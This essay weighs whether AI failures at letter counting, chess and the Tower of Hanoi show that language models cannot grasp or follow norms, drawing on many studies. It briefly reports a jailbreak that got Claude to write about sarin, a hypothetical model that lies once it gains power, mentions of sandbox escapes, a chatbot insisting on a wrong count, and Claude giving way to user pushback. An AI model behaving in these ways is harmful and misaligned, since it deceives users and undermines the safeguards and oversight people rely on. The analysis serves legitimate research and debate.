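# What basic AI failures show, and do not show, about whether language models can learn and follow norms

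## What is the argument from basic mistakes to hopeless alignment?

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, follow instructions and act on a user's behalf. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on such models. The best models do work that very few people can do. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

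Language models have also failed at tasks that most children manage. They have miscounted the letters in ordinary words. ChatGPT correctly said that a queen in chess cannot jump over a knight and explained why, but in an actual game it moved its queen over a knight. Grok 3 lost in four moves at a version of tic-tac-toe that differed from the usual game only in using the letters y and z, and then kept playing because it had missed its opponent's completed row. Google's AI search summary, when asked what to do on seeing your best friend kissing his own wife, recommended staying calm and avoiding immediate confrontation. The last three examples appear in the June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a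 blog note from July 2026, reports that leading models still sometimes make illegal chess moves.

Of these mistakes, only the advice about the kiss concerns a norm, a standard for what one ought to do. Norms include etiquette, explicit instructions and moral principles. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers, its users or people in general intend. One route to alignment is value learning, in which a system learns from data what people value and becomes disposed to act on it.

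Someone can grasp a norm without being disposed to follow it, or be disposed to follow it without grasping it. To grasp a norm is to judge correctly what it requires, including in new cases and when someone rewords a case in ways that should make no difference. To follow a norm is to act as it requires, even when another action would bring a reward. An embezzling accountant grasps the norm against theft but breaks it, while a polite tourist may be eager to follow local table manners without knowing what they are. Reciting a norm is easier than grasping or following it, as ChatGPT's explanation of how queens move shows.

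### Marcus's argument

The day after the essay, Marcus turned its examples into an argument about alignment on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. What Marcus (2025), in *The best simple argument for Pausing AI*, wrote there fits in a few lines:

1. Without the capacity to follow rules, alignment is hopeless.
2. A system that cannot reliably learn to keep simple rules, such as those of chess, cannot keep laws meant to protect people, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm humans, or better replacements for them.
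3. Language models cannot reliably follow rules such as those of chess.
4. So language models lack a precondition of alignment.

Marcus numbers the first two premises as one, but they need different kinds of support. The first is close to true by definition, because nobody can count on a system to act as intended if it cannot do what a rule says. A commenter under the post objected that no one knows how to write rules that would make any mind safe merely by following them. That is a fair point about the limits of rules, but Marcus can grant it because he only needs rule-following to be necessary for alignment, not sufficient.

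The third premise is empirical. Marcus cites games in which the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got illegal moves from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. He also cites an Apple study in which models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, the step from chess to laws. This premise treats rule-following as one general ability, with board games as an easy test of it and protecting human life as a hard one. That is a sensible rule of thumb for people. If someone explained the rules of chess and then broke them ten minutes later, we would reasonably hesitate to let them guard a reactor. But the rule of thumb comes from experience with people, whose abilities tend to be related in familiar ways, and applying it to a language model requires separate support.

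In the essay, Marcus attributes the chess errors to language models' lack of a world model, which is a persistent, updatable internal record of the things in some part of the world, such as which piece stands on which square. Ordinary chess programs keep such a record and revise it after every move. He argues that language models instead extract correlations between bits of language, which is enough for an opening that thousands of recorded games share but not for the middle of the game, where there are billions of possible positions.

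Marcus then extends the diagnosis to safety. Anthropic's standing instructions prohibit Claude from providing information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, led Claude to write page after page on making sarin. Marcus thinks Claude cannot enforce the instruction because it cannot connect the instruction's words to a model of biology or of the conversation it is in.

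If this is right, the illegal queen move and the sarin recipe come from the same defect, and the first is evidence about the second. But the essay does little to show this. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to extract a forbidden answer, whereas nobody had to trick ChatGPT into moving its queen over a knight. The sarin text would also look the same if Claude had represented both the instruction and the conversation correctly, but the attacker's prompt had outweighed the instruction. The chess errors would then have no bearing on the safety failure.

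### Three conclusions

Suppose that the four lines above hold. Readers could still take away any of these:

- Nobody should use this model in this safety-critical role.
- Models of this kind cannot grasp norms.
- Alignment is infeasible.

In the post, Marcus tentatively draws a general version of the conclusion about safety-critical roles. He writes that a system that cannot follow something like Asimov's laws should not run the world's military or infrastructure, so "perhaps" society should pause the widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical domains until it follows rules far more reliably. He adds that hype about language models is harmful because it speeds up their deployment.

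This conclusion follows if the model breaks the relevant rules too often for the stakes and nobody catches the errors in time. The cause of the errors does not matter, just as a bank can keep a careless clerk away from the vault without knowing why the clerk is careless. But the evidence must concern the relevant rules. How often a model would depart from a hospital's dosing protocol cannot be inferred from its rate of illegal chess moves, and could be much lower or much higher. The chess record is still a reason to measure before deploying, since it shows that a model that states a rule fluently may not follow it.

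Basic failures would show that language models cannot grasp norms only if three further claims were true. The failures would have to reflect a missing ability rather than a quirk of the test, judging norms would have to depend on that ability, and the gap would have to be inherent to language models, so that further training or outside tools could not close it. Even then, the conclusion would only be about whether models grasp norms, and would leave open whether they act on the norms they do grasp.

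The claim that alignment is infeasible covers every possible AI system, and Marcus's own material counts against basing it on mistakes at chess. Stockfish, the leading chess program, generates its candidate moves from explicit rules, so some machines do follow the rules of chess. An argument for infeasibility would have to show that nothing comparable can work for human norms, which have no agreed rulebook, and mistakes at board games don't help show that.

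Marcus has made stronger claims elsewhere than in his post, though he has not gone as far as calling alignment infeasible. Eight days before the post, Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, wrote that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them", which denies both that it understands instructions and that it follows them. He saw almost no hope of taming language models and hoped instead for different architectures that would be easier to instruct. In December 2025 he told a conference audience that "you can't really align them", referring to language models in general, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He argued that models hallucinate when told not to and may do harm when told not to. This is evidence that they follow instructions unreliably, but it could be true of a system that understood both instructions. In the same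 remarks he called for a much stronger solution to the alignment problem, which suggests that he does not think the problem is insoluble.

Marcus (2026) goes further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, asking for a pause in building "(or at least deploying)" what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align. He insists that the problem is unreliability, not excessive intelligence. He rejects a permanent ban and would lift the pause once the laboratories had fixed their problems. His preferred remedy is deterministic AI, which gives the same output for the same input. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test software. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a route planner has no means of hacking a website, so its clean record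 may owe more to its narrow powers than to its determinism.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result truly amazing but still judged current AI not trustworthy enough for many applications. The two judgments are compatible because Alpöge guided the work and the proof relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Marcus notes that this kind of verification is straightforward in mathematics and hard to get elsewhere. It is hard to get for norms, for example, because no program can certify that a piece of advice was considerate.

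There is a serious argument that alignment is infeasible, but it doesn't depend on basic mistakes such as miscounting letters. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Arvan (2025) compares two rules that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at a set moment and then lie. Every test before that moment fits both rules equally well, and researchers can test only a tiny share of the situations a model might meet, so Arvan argues that no amount of safety testing can establish which rule the model has. This argument applies equally to a model that plays flawless chess and one that moves its queen over a knight. Its weak point is the step from "consistent with the same data" to "equally credible". Endless strange hypotheses fit the past behaviour of any person or bridge, yet people still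 form reasonable expectations about both. Arvan half concedes this when he says that societies can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI as they get it from humans, through policing, deterrence and social incentives. He is arguing against the hope of verifying good values in advance, which is narrower than alignment as defined above. Marcus cites Arvan's list of misbehaving models with approval, but his own hope for more obedient architectures is hard to reconcile with Arvan's proof.

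### Replies to the conclusion

The replies under *The best simple argument for Pausing AI* mostly disputed Marcus's conclusion rather than his chess evidence. Several readers noticed that he calls for a pause only in certain uses of AI, although the title suggests a case for pausing AI itself. One pointed out that the argument, taken at face value, favours continued development, since language models that cannot yet follow rules need more work. Another argued that if frontier models are misaligned and close to being able to cause serious harm, safe limits on their use would be so tight that developing them would no longer be profitable. That would extend the argument from deployment to development, but it needs a premise about how dangerous the models are, and failing at chess is poor evidence for that.

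A different commenter asked Marcus to write "present LLMs" instead of "LLMs". Acher's games tested particular models in 2025. A claim that language models without outside tools will never keep to rules as complicated as those of chess, whatever their training, would need an explanation. The commenter said such a claim would be very interesting if someone could support it. Marcus's proposed explanation is that LLMs lack a world model, so much of the dispute depends on whether they do lack one and always will.

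One reader found the post "completely unconvincing" because humans do not follow rules reliably either. Institutions cope by having many people check one another's decisions, and they could do the same with AI. This objection shifts the question from whether a model makes mistakes to whether the whole arrangement makes fewer than the alternative, which is the right question for deployment. But cross-checking depends on the checkers making different mistakes, and ten copies of one model may well make the same ones.

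The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that nobody should deploy any system in a safety-critical domain without extensive testing, but was much more optimistic about getting AI to follow instructions reliably. The reply linked to a longer statement of that view, *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Barak, 2025). Barak counts technical alignment as solved when AI systems follow the intent as well as the words of their instructions and report faithfully on what they have done and why, whether or not they love humanity. Barak also holds that intelligence and obedience are independent. If that is true, we cannot readily infer disobedience from poor puzzle-solving or good conduct from brilliant mathematics.

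The essay states this optimism without arguing for it, as Barak acknowledges, so it shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't settle it. Barak does set a more useful standard than perfection, expecting ever better approximations to obedience. The comparison is to encryption, where a longer key can make an attacker's chance of success as low as one likes. Barak admits that we don't know whether alignment can be improved in a similar way. Barak worries more about partial success than outright failure, because models could become reliable enough that people trust them with sensitive work and discover their rare failures only afterwards. On this view, visible mistakes at tic-tac-toe at least alert people that a model is unreliable.

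Another commenter thought the greater danger was an AI that can follow rules perfectly well but has no inner motivation to follow human moral rules. A second argued similarly that training has made models highly competent at whatever earns a reward, but developers still cannot get them to follow the rules that developers care about. This worry does not depend on present models behaving badly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. Someone with this worry would not be reassured by a model that had stopped making illegal chess moves, because the worry is about whether models follow norms, and the skill needed to play legal chess is at most part of understanding them.

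## Why do language models miscount letters?

Miscounted letters have the best-understood cause of the basic mistakes that critics cite. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT told a user that "strawberry" contains two r's. When the user went through the word and counted three, ChatGPT complimented the user on cleverly splitting up the word but maintained that there were only two. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often several letters long, rather than as individual letters. This explains much of the error, even though ChatGPT appeared unable to count to three.

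### How text becomes tokens

Before text reaches the neural network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each chunk with a number. Most developers choose the chunks by byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. Suppose the whole training text is nine words: raw, raw, raw, raw, saw, saw, stop, stop, step.

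1. The vocabulary begins with the eight letters that occur, in alphabetical order: a is 1, e is 2, o is 3, p is 4, r is 5, s is 6, t is 7 and w is 8.
2. Within these words, "a" comes before "w" six times, more often than any other pair occurs. The method fuses them into a new entry, "aw", with the number 9.
3. The commonest pair is now "r" and "aw", with four occurrences. They become "raw", number 10.
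4. Next come "s" and "t", with three. They become "st", number 11.

A real tokenizer usually continues until its vocabulary has between 30,000 and 300,000 entries. It splits a new word by applying the same fusions in the same order. The word "straw" never occurs in the nine-word text, but it is split into "st" and "raw", so the network receives 11, 10. Nothing about the number 10 shows that it stands for three letters, or that the last two are the same as the last two in entry 9.

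GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The network looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted to help predict text. An embedding contains a token's spelling only to the extent that training has put it there. The model also has to learn spellings for many tokens, because writing "strawberry" with small changes in capitals, spacing and punctuation can involve 22 different tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has eleven entries for the word "apple".

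Models learn a good deal about spelling from clues in their training text, such as misspellings, words written out letter by letter, and related words that the tokenizer splits at different points. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed four models three worked examples and then asked them to spell out single tokens of five or more letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of them entirely correctly, and Amber 6.7B spelled 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui then trained small classifiers to identify the letters from the tokens' embeddings. For three of the four models, the classifiers recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. The network's later layers reconstructed the rest as the model spelled the word. For a language model, then, spelling a word is more like recalling a fact about it than looking at its letters.

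A tokenization artifact is an error caused by how a tokenizer splits text, not by a lack of the ability being tested. These errors also occur in tasks other than spelling. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes more than 11,000 trials in which ten open models had to replace certain words in a text and leave the rest unchanged. Some of the failures arose because different token sequences can print as the same text. In the toy vocabulary above, the sequences 11, 10 and 6, 7, 10 both print as "straw", so a model could change the tokens without changing the word. How a tokenizer splits text can also affect a model's safety behaviour.

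### Two studies that seem to disagree

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, found that the way a word splits into tokens hardly affects how well models count its letters. If tokens were to blame for miscounts, the split should matter more. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two large Llama models, about 175,000 strings and told them to answer with only a number. On average the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time. The correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word was -0.048, where 0 means no linear relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with the true count was -0.307, so words in which the letter occurs more often were harder.

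In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in eight open models. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% on one-token English words to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, it fell from 100% to 75%.

Uzan and Pinter asked how often a particular letter occurs in a word, whereas Larni and colleagues asked how many letters the word has in total. The second question requires the length of every token in the word, and one wrong length makes the total wrong. For example, Gemma 4 31B, whose tokenizer splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared", counted eleven letters in the word instead of ten.

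The larger problem is that six-token words are longer than one-token words, and the letters in longer words are harder to count however the words are tokenized. The fall from 97.7% to 46.2% doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of tokenization. If hidden letters were the cause, one-token words should also be the hardest, because the model receives each one as a single number. Models probably do well on them because they are short and common enough for models to have learned their lengths.

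Larni and colleagues also ran a better test, pairing each English word with a random string of the same length. Tokenizers have few long tokens that match random strings, so they split them into shorter ones, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. With four worked examples and no reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right length for 79% of English words and 97% of random strings, although familiarity should have favoured the English words. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English, and many comparisons on the benchmark's other tasks showed no clear difference. But of the 25 comparisons (out of 197) that did show a clear difference, the random strings were easier in 23. Strings with more tokens therefore tended to be easier than strings of the same length with fewer tokens, the reverse of what one would expect from the headline figure.

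Uzan and Pinter sampled evenly across word lengths from four to ten letters, but their correlation of -0.048 still includes some of the effect of length. Longer words have more tokens and are harder, so controlling for length would probably bring the correlation even closer to zero or make it slightly positive, which would fit the results for random strings.

So the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The number of tokens matters little, but long tokens hide information, especially about length and position. When Uzan and Pinter asked models for a letter's position, accuracy was lower for letters in longer tokens. For GPT-4o, the best model, the correlations were about -0.25, stronger than those for word length or anything else they measured. Position questions were also much harder overall. Models averaged 44% on a letter's first occurrence and 32% on its last.

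The weak correlation for letter counting does not rule out tokenization as a cause either. It shows that how a word is split into tokens makes little difference, but every word in the test reached the models as tokens. The stronger correlation with the true count may partly reflect guessing. The models tended to count too low, and a model that habitually answers "1" will be right whenever the letter occurs once. Mistral 7B beat a Llama model ten times its size at counting letters, but its accuracy also fell most steeply as the true count rose, as such a habit would produce.

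### Giving models the letters

To test whether a model's input causes its spelling errors, changing the input is better than correlating the errors with it. If new input units fix the model's spelling without changing its other abilities, the input was the problem, just as a child's eyesight was the problem if glasses cure the child's reading errors.

The obvious new unit is the byte, the small unit computers use to store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and in English each letter takes one. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted an existing token model, Olmo 3 7B, into one that reads bytes. The conversion required further training on a mix that included a small share of spelling exercises, so they also gave the original model the same training but kept its token input. Comparing the two models can separate the effect of the bytes from the effect of the exercises.

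| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3, tokens | Olmo 3 after the same training | Bolmo, bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling and letter manipulation | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other multiple-choice questions | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |

Of the almost 22 points Bolmo gained on spelling, 16 came from the extra training alone and about six from the bytes. The extra training also accounts for most of the loss in mathematics. Bytes do not guarantee good spelling. Three earlier byte-level models scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on the same test, below the token-based Olmo 3, though Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 was trained on far more text. They also noticed that without the exercises, byte-level models did not learn spelling during the short conversion. Bolmo is also only a partial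 test of bytes, because it keeps the old token embeddings as an extra input and groups its bytes much as the old tokenizer did.

The middle column may be the most informative. A model that still received tokens improved by 16 points at spelling after further training in which spelling exercises made up about 0.04% of the material, and it did not improve at mathematics or science. Its earlier weakness was therefore mostly a lack of knowledge about spelling, which tokens hide and ordinary text seldom teaches. So little practice should not have removed so much of the weakness if it had come from a general inability to reason or follow instructions.

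Rabe and colleagues made a smaller change, adding each token's spelling to its embedding. They trained models with and without the addition on the same data in the same order, with no extra exercises. In the largest pair, with roughly 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the addition raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a given letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could reverse any word, and both usually wrote the word forwards. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results show that a model can be given the spelling of each token and still be bad at using it.

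### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it shows under particular test conditions. Someone who speaks Thai fluently but has never learned to read it may well guess wrong when asked how many times a certain letter occurs in a word they hear. That would be no reason to doubt that they can count or that they understand the word. They lack access to the spelling, and could answer correctly for any word whose spelling they had memorized.

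Language models are in a similar position, except that part of the missing information may already be inside them. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models (two to nine billion parameters) to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models had to answer without writing anything out first. The right answer was always one, two or three, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Some nearly always answered "1".

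Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct count from a network's internal activity. At the end of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. The final layers lowered the probability of the right answer and raised that of the answer the model usually gives.

Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer and fail to express it. The probes support a weaker conclusion, because a classifier can succeed whenever the information is present, even if the model has no way of using it. The probes were also less accurate at the point where the model had to give its answer, so some of the information had not reached that point. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation of the errors, that these models have no information about letters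 at all.

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters. One task was to find phone, card and identity numbers in a text and cover certain digits with asterisks. GPT-4 scored 0.92 out of 1 at identifying which numbers to mask, but produced exactly the required text only 59% of the time. Its main difficulty was placing the asterisks rather than grasping the privacy rule, which the second figure alone would not show. A person whose number leaks is harmed either way. But few norms depend on the position of a character, so these errors reveal little about how models handle other norms.

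### What still trips models in late 2026

Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of 2024 got letter counts wrong about half the time. The leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but this is weak evidence that they can count letters in general. TechRadar reported that ChatGPT passed the strawberry test but then failed on "cranberry", which suggested that the fix covered only specific cases. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues got ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini to make mistakes on variants such as made-up words and a "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r.

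They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. That is plausible, but the training could also have been unintentional. The question and its answer have been all over the internet since 2024, so training data drawn from recent web pages will have included both. Either way, the question is no longer a good test of letter counting. Made-up words are a better test because no model can have memorized their spelling.

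Mistakes with ordinary words also continue in some products. Yank-Jacobs noted in June 2026 that Google's AI search summary kept finding p's in "Google". In September, a video circulated in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice mode described its underlying model as GPT-6, but that an OpenAI employee explained it ran on an older one. The voice mode could have passed the question to a stronger model but did not. Such a failure is a fair complaint about the product but is weak evidence about the best models.

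Models do much better when they can write before they answer. If a model first spells a word out with spaces or hyphens, each letter becomes close to its own token, and the model can then count them. Reasoning models often do this unprompted. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, a model had to list every difference between two grids of characters. GPT-4 scored 0.04 out of 1, while GPT-5, which reasons first, scored 0.98 and wrote about 80 times as much text as GPT-4.

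GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways, so it is fairer to compare one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, at two reasoning settings. On the same task, it scored 0.58 at the low setting and 0.95 at the high one. Small models gained much less from reasoning, and one with seven billion parameters mostly did worse than the ordinary model it was built on. Reasoning can hurt larger models too. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B was right about palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

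A model with access to a code interpreter can avoid the problem by writing one short line of code to count the r's in "strawberry". It only needs to recognize that it should use the tool. The voice mode failed at this step when it did not pass its question on.

### What tokenization does not explain

ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" aloud and still said that it had three e's instead of four. The letters were available by then, so tokenization is a poor explanation for the error. The model may have miscounted, or it may have stuck to its first answer despite the spelling. The models that Rabe and colleagues tested also still got almost three in four answers wrong after they were given the spelling.

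Language models also miscount things other than letters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a gap between models' internal information and their answers when they count repetitions of whole tokens, much like the gap Datta and colleagues found for letters. Models also miscount items in lists, and *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) finds more than one kind of failure in that task.

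Tracking position is even harder. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two numbered characters, such as the 812th and the 840th. With four worked examples, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, and most scored below 1%. Tokenization contributes to the difficulty, because finding the passage requires the length of every token before it. But the model must also keep a running total over hundreds or thousands of characters, and a single error makes the answer wrong.

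The test was also hard because none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters or could run code, and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response left little room to number every character. Most people would lose their place too unless they marked off the characters on paper. Besides spelling, the task requires state tracking, as chess does. State tracking means keeping an accurate record of a situation as it changes step by step.

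## Do illegal chess moves show that a model cannot follow rules?

Illegal chess moves do not show that a language model cannot follow rules. Whether a move is legal depends on where every piece stands, and models often play without seeing the board, so they have to work out the position from all the moves so far. Several different faults can produce the same illegal move, and a model that breaks the rules under some conditions may follow them for whole games under others. Illegal moves are still a good reason for caution, because they show that a model can recite a rule and then break it.

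Marcus chose good examples. The rules of chess are short, exact and public, and models have presumably read more recorded games than any person could. In the Tower of Hanoi, which is simpler still, a player moves one disc at a time, takes only the top disc from a peg, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI*, Marcus writes that failures at this puzzle are "not a token-related artifact". He is right, because nothing in the puzzle depends on the letters inside a token. If a model cannot follow rules this easy, it is natural to doubt that it will follow harder ones.

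### How often models break the rules of chess

Marcus takes his chess evidence from Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), an analysis of 878 games between OpenAI models and chess programs. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, GPT-4 made an illegal move in 30 of 94 games (32%). Only 0.66% of its moves were illegal, because it made about 48 moves in an average game.

Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, spoiled 16% of its 439 games against Stockfish, but usually without breaking the rules of movement. In 49 of the 70 spoiled games it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, nearly always when it was playing Black and losing. This looks more like resigning than cheating. In other games it moved a pawn to the last rank without naming the piece it became. Acher found only eight real breaches, such as jumping over a piece or exposing its own king to capture, or about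 one in every 2,900 moves. This fits the earlier *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), which reported no invalid move by the same model in at least a few thousand.

GPT-4 was better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at most things, but it made illegal moves far more often. Acher suspects that training GPT-4 for conversation caused this. A later experiment suggests that such training makes the ability to play harder to bring out but doesn't remove it. The programmer Simon Willison reported in 2024 that the blogger Dynomight had got GPT-4o, another chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Showing it three worked examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one helped most.

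Models that reason before they answer do better still. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models each play 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. A model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went ten turns without moving. Such errors ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, the model whose illegal moves Marcus cites, lost no games this way at either of two settings, and it won all 30 at the higher one. But DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games to invalid replies, so it is an exception to the claim now on the project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard* that the reasoning models of 2025 "nailed both instruction following and chess skill".

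Acher reports in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a prepared sequence of four moves led GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, into an illegal move. Earlier models, including o3, had failed in much the same way. He calls it a very specific example. The sequence was picked because it works, so it proves that the weakness exists but gives little evidence of how often the weakness matters in ordinary play.

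More recent figures come from the online benchmark ChessBench, as summarized in a July 2026 paper of the same name. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that the best model still forfeits up to 8.5% of games through illegal moves. That figure is an upper bound inferred from the benchmark's "coherence" score, not a count of forfeited games. The score is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 91.5% of its games contained no illegal move, which leaves at most 8.5% that did. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest player on the benchmark, and 28% for o3.

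The summary's interpretation is less trustworthy than its numbers. Claude wrote the summary at the request of the blogger jonathan, who reports that Claude first disputed the thesis and adopted it after repeated pushback. The summary also claims that people, unlike the models, almost never make an illegal move once they have learned the rules. It gives no data for this, and most people play with a board in front of them.

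### Three faults that look alike

A model may make an illegal chess move because it has not learned the rule or because it has lost track of the position. It may also have both right and still make an illegal move. More teaching might fix the first case, and showing the model the board may be enough to fix the second. The third case is more worrying for alignment, since better information would not help.

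Researchers can separate the faults by giving a model more and more help and seeing which errors remain.

| What the model receives each turn | What it still has to do | What its errors can no longer come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moves so far | Work out the position, apply the rules, choose | |
| The full position | Apply the rules, choose | Losing track of earlier moves |
| The full position and all legal moves | Choose a move and write it down | Losing track, or misapplying the rules |

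Researchers can also test tracking alone. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cooper in which a model reads the moves of a game and must write out the final position, without choosing a move.

Carlini gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct puzzles from real chess games, with two different histories for the same position. One was the game as people had played it, and the other was a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. With the absurd history, the model solved half as many puzzles. Carlini thinks the strange moves may have confused the model's record of the board. But he also suggests that they may have marked the players as weak, so that a weak move became the most likely continuation. In that case, the model had the board right and was predicting the players' next move, as it was trained to do, rather than looking for the best one.

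A model that is given the full position does not need to remember earlier moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the position at every turn but does not list the legal moves, and a model loses if it fails four times to produce one. Models available in February 2026 still differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1,325 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236, on a scale that puts the weakest model at zero. The ratings combine forfeits with poor but legal play, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap came from breaking rules. At the tournament that launched the platform in August 2025, according to The Spectator, play was woeful, but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, which means the losers of those games followed the rules but chose bad moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* tests the choice of move more directly by giving models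 100 new positions, each with a single best move.

Models can also misjudge legality when they have the whole position. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate chess positions, and the models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the illegal ones. They also rotated legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves each side's chances essentially the same. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal. At most 10.6% of the 500 pairs of original and rotated positions received evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other.

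This result supports Marcus more than any single illegal move does. Someone who grasps a norm also judges reworded cases correctly. By that standard, these models had not fully grasped what makes a position legal, even if they could recite the rules. Part of the problem may be that they misread the positions, since they received each one as a line of letters and digits, and turning the board scrambles that line.

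In the ChessBench summary, Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when given a list of them. A list spares the model both tracking the board and applying the rules, so the jump cannot show which was the problem, although the summary treats it as confirmation that models lose track of the board. Neither problem explains why 27% of Claude's moves were still illegal when it only had to copy one from the list. More than 99% of GPT-4's moves were legal in 2023, so a rate as low as 8% also suggests a problem with the format of the answers or with the test itself.

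Kolasani and colleagues varied more systematically how much help the models got. They scored each model by its wins plus half its draws against the random opponent. When they put the board and the legal moves into every prompt, so that the model only had to name a move, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7% and Grok 3 Mini's from 61.7% to 71.7%. When they instead removed the option of asking for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell to 36.7%, but o4-mini's rose to 86.7%. Each setting had only 30 games, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, o4-mini evidently could work out legal moves for itself, and much of its difficulty was with the procedure for requesting information. Grok 3 Mini seems to have needed the list. Their fairly similar starting scores would not have shown that the two models had different faults.

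### The Tower of Hanoi and long tasks

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum. Marcus complains that models fail with "9 pegs". He means nine discs, which take at least 511 moves.

His source is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size, with 25 attempts for each model and size. A program checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc tower almost every time, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below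 their output limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave the solution procedure and they only had to carry out the steps.

That last finding is the strongest part of the case, because a model that fails when given the method has failed to follow instructions, rather than to discover the method. But a failed attempt at the tower puzzle may contain hundreds of correct moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of making n moves without an error is pⁿ.

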